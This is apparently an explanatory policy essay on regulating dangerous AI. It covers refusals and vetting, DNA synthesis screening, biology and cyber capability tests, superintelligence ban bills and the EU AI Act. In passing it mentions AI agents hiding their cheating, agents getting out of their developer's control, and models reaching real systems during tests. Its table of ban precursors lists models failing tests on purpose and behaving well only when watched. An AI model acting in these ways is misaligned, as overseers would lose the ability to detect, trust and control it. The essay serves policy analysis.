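Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block those the training misses. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Developers therefore also watch for repeated attempts, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI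 considers risky.

Refusals also block honest users. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a model about viruses plans an attack. A filter that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest users would turn away about a thousand of them for every attacker who asks. Vetting reduces these wrongful refusals. A developer can check a researcher's identity, employer and reason for asking, then allow help that it refuses to the public.

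Before a model is trained, developers can leave the most hazardous biological data out of its training set, and the laboratories that hold such data can limit access to approved researchers on secure systems. Anyone who later tricks the model into answering dangerous questions will then learn less from it, but the model may also be less useful for developing vaccines.

### Screening orders for DNA

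The screening of synthetic DNA orders is changing faster than any other control on physical materials. The manufacturer checks who each customer is and what they are ordering. American companies long did this voluntarily, but on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money.

Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, but NIST will now test their screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

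The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must generally refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

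The gap named in that title is serious, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also warned that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Both spoke to the journal *Science*, and 王 (2026) summarised its report in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

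Screening systems compare orders with known dangerous sequences, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look different while keeping its dangerous function. Screening will therefore need to predict a sequence's function as well as check its similarity to known threats.

Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the rules. The Senate version, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to set requirements for gene synthesis providers, according to Senator Cotton's office. Several large DNA manufacturers endorse it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. Suppliers that screen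 orders have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

An American law would not bind foreign suppliers that sell elsewhere. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many would adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

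### How much does AI help a beginner?

The case for restricting models in biology depends on whether they help people do things they otherwise couldn't. A model may answer exam questions about viruses well and still be of little use to someone who has never handled a pipette. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices in a laboratory.

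Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

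Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to mean anything. At growing cells, 69 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without it, though chance could also explain this result. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and as a group they led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

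The models were weakest at tasks that required precise technical choices, often giving wrong genetic sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those who used AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

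Still, the trial's figures for the core tasks are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about seven percentage points, so a developer whose capability threshold was a ten-point rise could reasonably have concluded that these models were below it. That conclusion applies only to beginners with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and mid-2025 models. The trial didn't test whether AI could help them obtain materials or set up a laboratory, or how much it helps trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

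We can learn even less from it about the models of late 2026. A later model that gave correct sequences would remove one of the main obstacles the participants faced. People also learn to use AI better, and developers build tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is good evidence that a model's high score on a biology test doesn't automatically make a beginner who uses it dangerous, but regulators would need to repeat the experiment with each major generation of models.

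Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. The trial doesn't contradict the judgement about Opus 5.5, since it used models more than a year older.

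### An AI attack on a well-defended network

In computer security, testers can let a model attempt the whole task, because a simulated network behaves much like a real one. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months building the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

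| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. An alert security team might have noticed the intruder during a typical 15-hour run, although many organisations have nobody watching at night.

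The AI Security Institute says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The same run could be a valuable service. A hospital that paid $168 for an attack on a copy of its own network would learn how an intruder might get in, and could then fix the weakness. The owner's consent determines whether the run is a crime or a safety check, since the model uses the same skill in both cases.

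So far, defenders seem to have made more visible use of AI. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, but Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, expects one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital, for instance, has to make sure that an automatic repair won't shut down its equipment, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about.

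### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic limited the model to important industry partners so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, easier test by the AI Security Institute, a 32-step attack that the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

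The partners' head start was short. By early May, the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the institute's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6, a gap within the margin of error. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

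Even so, restricting access to a model for a few weeks can be worthwhile if the partners include the makers of widely used software. When one of them repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had access to the model. But a company acting alone can't guarantee this delay, because a rival may release an equally capable model the next day. A law that applied the same conditions to every developer would make the delay more dependable.

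### Ban the purpose, restrict the strongest tools, permit the rest

These cases suggest a middle option between banning a field and leaving it open.

| Treatment | In biology | In computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Making biological weapons, and a few experiments too dangerous for anyone | Breaking into systems without the owner's permission |
| Restrict access | Detailed AI help with dangerous pathogens, hazardous data, some synthetic DNA | Models that can break into well-defended networks unaided |
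| Permit | Teaching, diagnosis and most medical research | Ordinary programming and routine security checks |

The bans in the top row mostly exist already. Access rules, which are a form of licensing, provide most of the prevention.

A security company might have to prove that its client owns a network before a model will attack it. The model's developer would keep records, and an outside body could check a sample of them. Similar conditions should apply to developers' own tests. Vetting customers isn't enough if models can reach real systems during tests, as models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

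This approach preserves more beneficial work than a ban on the whole field and prevents more harm than a ban on harmful purposes alone. It depends on regulators defining the restricted group well. If they include every model that can explain how a virus works, they will burden schools and doctors. They should also require less evidence of danger to restrict help with biology than help with hacking, because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, while engineers can rebuild a damaged network.

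### Can access rules survive downloadable models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it on their own computers. The developer can't see who uses it, cut off a criminal or withdraw it later, and users can remove its safeguards. A rule that limits access to the best models on company servers may therefore only delay the spread of their abilities.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models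 will repeat the latest jumps in ability, so the gap could be longer.

A head start of a few months helps in computer security, because software makers can repair flaws and organisations can install the updates before criminals have the same tools. It helps much less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer and many defences need years of investment. Biological risks therefore call for stronger controls on physical materials, which still work after a model is out of its developer's control. They also call for testing models before publication to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer whose model failed the test could still offer it through a controlled service.

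Such a rule would sacrifice some benefits of downloadable models, which let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines and let researchers study how a model works in ways that closed services don't allow. A sensible rule would block only models above a dangerous capability threshold and leave the great majority available to download. It would also need cooperation from countries whose companies publish the strongest downloadable models.

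### Does restricted access favour large firms?

When Anthropic chose partners for Mythos Preview, the firms it left out had to wait. If only large companies keep access to the best security tools, they will be able to sell safer products, and a small competitor may lose customers through no fault of its own. Developers could also favour their business partners and justify it as caution. In biology, famous universities would pass vetting more easily than a small laboratory fighting an outbreak in a poor country.

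Large firms' repairs only partly protect small ones. A small company gets updates for its operating system, but nobody at a large firm will search for flaws in software the small company wrote for itself. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that AI has changed the calculation of risk for all organisations, so limiting help to the largest would leave many targets exposed.

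A better answer is to have a public body, rather than the developer, choose the users. It could publish the conditions for access, decide applications by a deadline and hear appeals. Small organisations could apply through an approved security firm or university instead of building their own secure facilities. Governments could pay for checks on hospitals and water companies. Each restriction could expire after a few months unless the regulator showed that it was still needed. Expiry would work better in computer security, where the advantage of restricted access fades quickly, than in biology, where some restrictions may have to be permanent.

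## Can a ban on superintelligence be written clearly enough to apply?

Access rules rely on developers being able to choose who uses a model and cut off anyone who abuses it. They would offer little protection against superintelligence, because the main fear is that such a system would pursue its own aims, even if its owner wanted only to cure diseases, and that nobody could stop it. Supporters of a ban therefore want to stop people from building it for any purpose.

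A ban on superintelligence is harder to write than a ban on AI in nuclear command. Engineers know whether they have connected a program to a missile, but a company that trains a larger model finds out what the model can do only after training it. Superintelligence also has no agreed definition, as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* notes. If a law can send engineers to prison, they need to know in advance which systems it covers.

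### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The prohibition would end only when a broad consensus of scientists held that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported going ahead. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both conditions.

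The proposed moratorium therefore has no end date. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that the conditions had been met, or whether a consensus means 60 or 95 per cent of researchers. The scientific condition would be especially hard to meet, because researchers would have to agree about a system they couldn't test without first building it. They could study weaker systems or look for mathematical proofs, but either might take decades.

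In June 2026 Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who had signed the statement, argued for a national ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He considers the danger comparable to nuclear war, except that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists have no such reassuring calculation, and that many are warning of the opposite.

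Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. The country's AI Security Institute can't enforce a ban, since it tests models only when companies agree. Browne expects other governments to join because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government that thinks it could control superintelligence will expect to gain from it. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

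### Two tiers in one American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill is a two-tier scheme that sorts AI by the power of the system rather than by its use. It would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. From the accounts by Stan and Roll Call, a company working on an advanced system would go through these steps:

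1. It stops development as soon as the law takes effect.
2. It waits until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
3. It obtains a charter from the department, which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need.
4. It submits a plan before it starts developing a new system.
5. It gets final approval before it releases the system to the public.

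The EU's AI Act uses the same figure of 10<sup>25</sup>, but only to decide who must test models and report on them. It is a low threshold for stopping work. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach it in about three days. The pause would therefore cover routine work at every large laboratory. As training methods improved, more small developers would also reach the same abilities while staying below the threshold.

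The condition for ending the pause is also a problem. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, so a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured AI could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. A fixed date for the rules, with a vote in Congress if the department missed it, would reduce the president's discretion.

The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office did not explain how this would work. Individual states normally charter American companies, so the simplest method might be to revoke the new federal charter.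 That would end a company's work on advanced AI but let it keep its other businesses.

Several people who work at AI companies support the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Republicans control Congress, where even much milder AI bills have struggled, and Trump has resisted more oversight. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

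### Which existing models might the ban catch?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. An early summary from the Office of Senator Sanders covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. According to Stan, the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only equals people no longer qualifies, nor does one that beats them in many domains or tasks but not most.

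The early wording would probably have covered the strongest models of the time. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. If Astra fits that description, it would have met the early definition, although hardly anyone would call it superintelligent.

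The introduced wording is narrower, but its effect depends on which people the model has to beat. Suppose examiners draw up a list of 100 mental tasks and get these results for a model:

| Compared with | Model is better | About equal | Model is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 70 tasks | 15 tasks | 15 tasks |
| A specialist in each task | 35 tasks | 15 tasks | 50 tasks |

The early wording would cover this model on either comparison, since the model matches or beats specialists at 50 tasks. The introduced wording would cover it if the law meant a comparison with an average adult, but not with specialists. The list of tasks matters just as much. If the examiners counted programming in 20 languages as 20 tasks, the model would score higher. If they added 60 tasks that require learning a job over several months, the model might score below half even against the average adult.

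The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, would plausibly outperform an average adult at most tasks that people do at a keyboard, so a court that used that comparison could find them illegal. If the court compared them with the best specialists in every field instead, the result would depend on which tasks were included.

Both versions of the bill have a second definition, based on what a system could do to humanity. The early summary covered AI able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is broad, and a prosecutor could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is skilled enough at breaking into networks to undermine a government agency. According to Stan, the introduced text covers only the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No public evidence shows that any current model could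 achieve that, but nobody has a test for it.

Reports also differ on how the bill treats a third group of systems. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the precursors trigger the permanent ban, the bill would ban more models for having them than for meeting its definition of superintelligence. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help with existing chemical or biological weapons, and Axios notes that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

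In that case the department would have few advanced systems left to license. The bill makes more sense if the precursors only lead to closer review. The early summary supports that reading, because it has the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from AI systems. Congress would still need to make this clear in the bill's text, since a developer who guessed wrong could go to prison.

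### Defining a danger by its result

A lawyer's essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticises proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction. It argues that if a court has to wait for extinction to know whether the ban applied, no court will be left to enforce it. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague terms because society survives an occasional wrong verdict. The essay also warns that companies will work right up to any unclear line, as multinationals do with tax. Multinationals that avoid tax may still pay some, but a ban on superintelligence that companies can "80% avoid" would be useless.

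Neither the American bill nor its British counterpart is quite as bad as the proposals the essay attacks, because the test in both is what a system could do rather than what it has done. The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. A prosecutor could bring a case before any such defeat happened, but would have to convince a jury that the system was capable of it.

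American courts might find a ban on models that could disempower humanity too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that classed a crime as violent if it presented a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical case of the crime and guess how risky it was. Jurors would have to imagine far more to decide whether a model could disempower humanity. The court did not object to laws that ask juries to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did, so a ban tied to recorded test results would be easier to defend.

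The essay proposes banning measurable precursors to superintelligence. It cites nuclear agreements, which refer to 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, it suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for abilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception.

The nuclear comparison is useful, but it supports a slightly different remedy. Nuclear law bans the weapon and uses measurable quantities mainly to decide what needs checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan inspections, because that much material might be enough for a bomb. A country may own more for peaceful purposes if it can account for it. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, not a treaty. An AI law could likewise use precursors to trigger inspections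 and stop orders without making each precursor a crime.

Automatic punishment is also unfair for AI because a dangerous ability may appear unexpectedly during training, whereas an engineer can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb. The essay favours strict liability, under which a developer is liable even without intent or carelessness. That would be reasonable for a fine or an order to stop work. If it led to prison, a developer who discovered an unexpected ability would have a strong reason to hide it.

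### How measurable are the precursors?

ControlAI's bill is the most detailed attempt to list precursors to superintelligence, and it treats them in three ways. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report suspected offences. Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in four skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The bill would ban automated AI research outright, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

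The table below tests these and other proposed precursors for clarity and ease of evasion.

| Precursor | How to measure it | What remains unclear | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Count training operations from the developer's records | Very little | Train more efficiently |
| Breaking into networks unaided | Run the model repeatedly on a fixed test network | How strong the defences must be | Make the model fail on purpose |
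| Copying itself and staying in operation | Let it try in a sealed copy of the internet | How much human help is allowed | Leave one step to a person |
| Acquiring money | Give it a small budget in a simulated market | How much money is too much | Earn it through many small accounts |
| Manipulating people into serious harm | No ethical direct test, since volunteers might come to harm | When persuasion becomes manipulation | Have the model behave well when watched |
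| Changing its own functions | Log every change to the model | Whether saving notes for later counts | Have one model change another |
| Automated AI research | Check who approved each stage | How much influence the AI may have | Approve its plans without reading them |

Computing power is the easiest criterion to measure but the weakest indicator of danger. Manipulation is more closely tied to the danger but very difficult to test. Replication is probably the best compromise if the law defines it carefully. Simple computer viruses already copy themselves, so the test would have to require more, such as finding a new machine, paying for it and continuing to run after the operators order a shutdown. If a model did all this in a sealed test, that would show that people might be unable to stop it. A model's failure would prove less, because the testers might have given it too little time or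 the wrong tools.

Hacking skill can be tested clearly, but a ban based on it would be a bad one because defenders need the same skill. The AI Security Institute, for example, could state exactly how often GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its network. Under ControlAI's bill, if a developer's work leads to a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought or unreasonably went ahead to convict it of recklessness. But hacking skill tends to rise with general programming skill, so nearly every better programming model could trigger the presumption.

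"Material" is also a vague threshold. It means an improvement that a qualified expert would consider meaningful, and two experts could easily disagree. The government could set numerical thresholds by regulation, but the bill would treat them only as evidence. A developer could therefore stay below the official number and still face prosecution. This prevents developers from evading the ban by staying just under the number, but it also removes the certainty that precursors were supposed to provide.

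The ban on automated research has a similar trade-off. It would apply when an AI system significantly shapes the goals or methods of research and no person has approved them before each important stage. An employee could comply by approving every plan without reading it, though even this would slow the research and leave a record. The definition also covers AI that tests other AI, so a safety team might break the law by letting one model search freely for dangerous behaviour in another. Good intentions are not a defence under the bill.

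The British bill probably won't become law in this form. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government told MLex that the ban was not the "right approach", but it is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Would the ban outlaw useful general AI?

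A system that did most mental work better than people could be an excellent doctor, engineer and chemist. A ban based on general ability would prohibit it even if it always obeyed its users. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI replies that governments can ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors while leaving "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched. Casar, who hopes for medical breakthroughs, similarly says the American bill would not pause all AI.

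This reply works for a program that reads X-rays or predicts protein shapes, but not for a single system that can do both and also run a laboratory, which is the kind of AI critics fear losing. A definition based on escaping control is better here because it does not rule out a system for its intelligence alone. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal, defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A medical system that inspectors could reliably switch off would not meet all three parts. But a system with general skill may also be able to escape control, in which case the useful system and the dangerous one would be the same.

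The value of what a ban gives up can be compared roughly with the danger. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption. Delaying it by ten years would then cost 300 million lives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives. The two losses are equal when the risk is

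300 million ÷ 8 billion = 3.75 per cent

On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it removes the risk and the risk is above 3.75 per cent. If the delay only halves the risk, the threshold is 7.5 per cent. The calculation treats the experts' guesses as measurements and leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for delay. Still, it shows why someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably oppose even a ten-year ban, and why the benefits are too large to ignore.

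One argument against a permanent ban is that if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, each further year of prohibition would sacrifice its benefits for little extra safety. Congress could repeal the law, but it would be better to set conditions for lifting the ban, as the October statement does. Congress would have to turn those conditions into tests that an independent body could apply.

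### Would strict safety standards be enough?

A regulator might not need to define superintelligence if developers had to show that a powerful system was safe before training or releasing it, because an uncontrollable system would fail that test whatever it was called. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a milder version of this argument, in which governments rely on incident reports, audits and enforcement. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would also rely on outside tests and give the government power to block risky training.

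Audits and incident reports are too weak by themselves because they may reveal a loss of control only after it has happened. A strict licence would be better, but like Miotti's earlier plan to make developers prove that their systems are safe, it would work as a ban until researchers knew how to prove this.

The Sanders-Casar bill already includes such a licence in its second tier, so the permanent ban adds protection mainly against a lax regulator. Officials might approve a dangerous system because a company lobbied them or they feared China would build it first. An outright ban would take that choice away from them only if it defined superintelligence clearly. If the definition were vague, they could decide that the system isn't superintelligent and approve it anyway.

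### Is the danger too speculative for criminal law?

In a written answer for the British government, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd acknowledges "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but says its possibility "must be taken seriously". Such uncertainty can justify monitoring and stop orders, but it is a weaker reason to imprison someone, especially for building a machine that nobody has seen and that might be harmless.

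Supporters can reply that criminal law already punishes people for creating dangers. Drunk drivers can go to prison even if they get home safely, and states punish unauthorised work on nuclear weapons long before an explosion. These examples support prison for breaking a clear rule, since a driver can know the alcohol limit and a weapons engineer knows what a weapon is. They don't yet support prison for breaking a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence hasn't been defined that clearly.

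Legislators could avoid much of the problem by attaching criminal penalties to acts a developer can recognise. It would be a crime to train above the threshold without a charter, lie to inspectors, or continue after an order to stop. Nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a model was superintelligent. The regulator would make that judgement from test results, and a developer could challenge it in court while the work stayed on hold.

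ControlAI's bill already includes some of these measures. Ministers could order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill came close to a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law. The bill would also protect people who reported an accidental result after taking the required precautions, which matters because developers will often be the first to learn that a model has exceeded a limit. That protection would not have been enough in July 2026, when, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got out. A law that requires developers to stop dangerous work must therefore also require them to monitor for it and keep records that an inspector can check.

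## How does staged regulation of everyday uses work in practice?

Europe's AI Act already includes duties to monitor AI systems and keep records for inspectors, for both hiring programs and the most powerful models. But the strict rules for hiring programs and similar everyday uses don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to start. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, so bans have been easier to start than staged regulation.

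### Four levels, and separate rules for models

The overview page European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems.

| Level | Examples | What the Act demands |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk systems | Programs that sort CVs, score exams or assess borrowers | Strict requirements before sale, and monitoring afterwards |
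| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark what it generates |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Almost nothing |

A product can fall under two levels at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is a high-risk system, and it must also tell them that it is a machine.

A system can count as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and border control. It can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already needs an outside check.

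The levels depend on what a system is for, so they don't suit a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. Lawmakers added such models to the law after the first draft, as generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. Their developers must document each model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. When a vendor builds a hiring program on a general-purpose model, the developer is responsible for the model and the vendor for the program.

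### A hiring program's route to market

Consider again the program that ranks applicants for a chain of shops and marks down people with a gap in their employment record. Once the high-risk rules apply, a new program of this kind will go through these steps:

1. The vendor checks that no feature is illegal. If the program guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, the vendor would have to remove that feature.
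2. The vendor classifies the program. Software that sorts CVs is on the high-risk list. A tool with a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, could escape the strict requirements if the vendor documented the reasons and registered it. A program that profiles people can't escape in this way.
3. The vendor checks the training data for bias, tests the program's accuracy and security, writes technical documentation, and builds in activity logs and a way for people to oversee the program.
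4. The vendor declares that the program meets the requirements, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and registers it in an EU database.
5. The chain of shops assigns trained staff to oversee the program, keeps its logs and tells applicants that it uses AI.
6. The vendor tracks how the program performs, corrects faults and reports serious incidents. Authorities can order the vendor to withdraw it.

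In the EU, the vendor of a hiring program tests it and needs no authority's approval before selling it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need an outside assessor, as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Testing by the vendor costs less and takes less time than licensing, but the company that judges the program also profits from selling it.

A check for bias before the sale should reveal that the program marks down people with gaps in their work history, who include many mothers and people who have been seriously ill. Monitoring after the sale is less likely to reveal the error, because the chain sees how its hires perform but never finds out how well the people it rejected would have worked. The chain could look for good applicants among those rejected by interviewing a random sample of the people the program ranked low.

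To check whether the program disadvantages people who have been ill, someone needs to know which applicants have been ill, and privacy law restricts the use of health data. The Omnibus now lets employers as well as vendors use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards, but it doesn't require employers to check for bias.

### Why the bans started first

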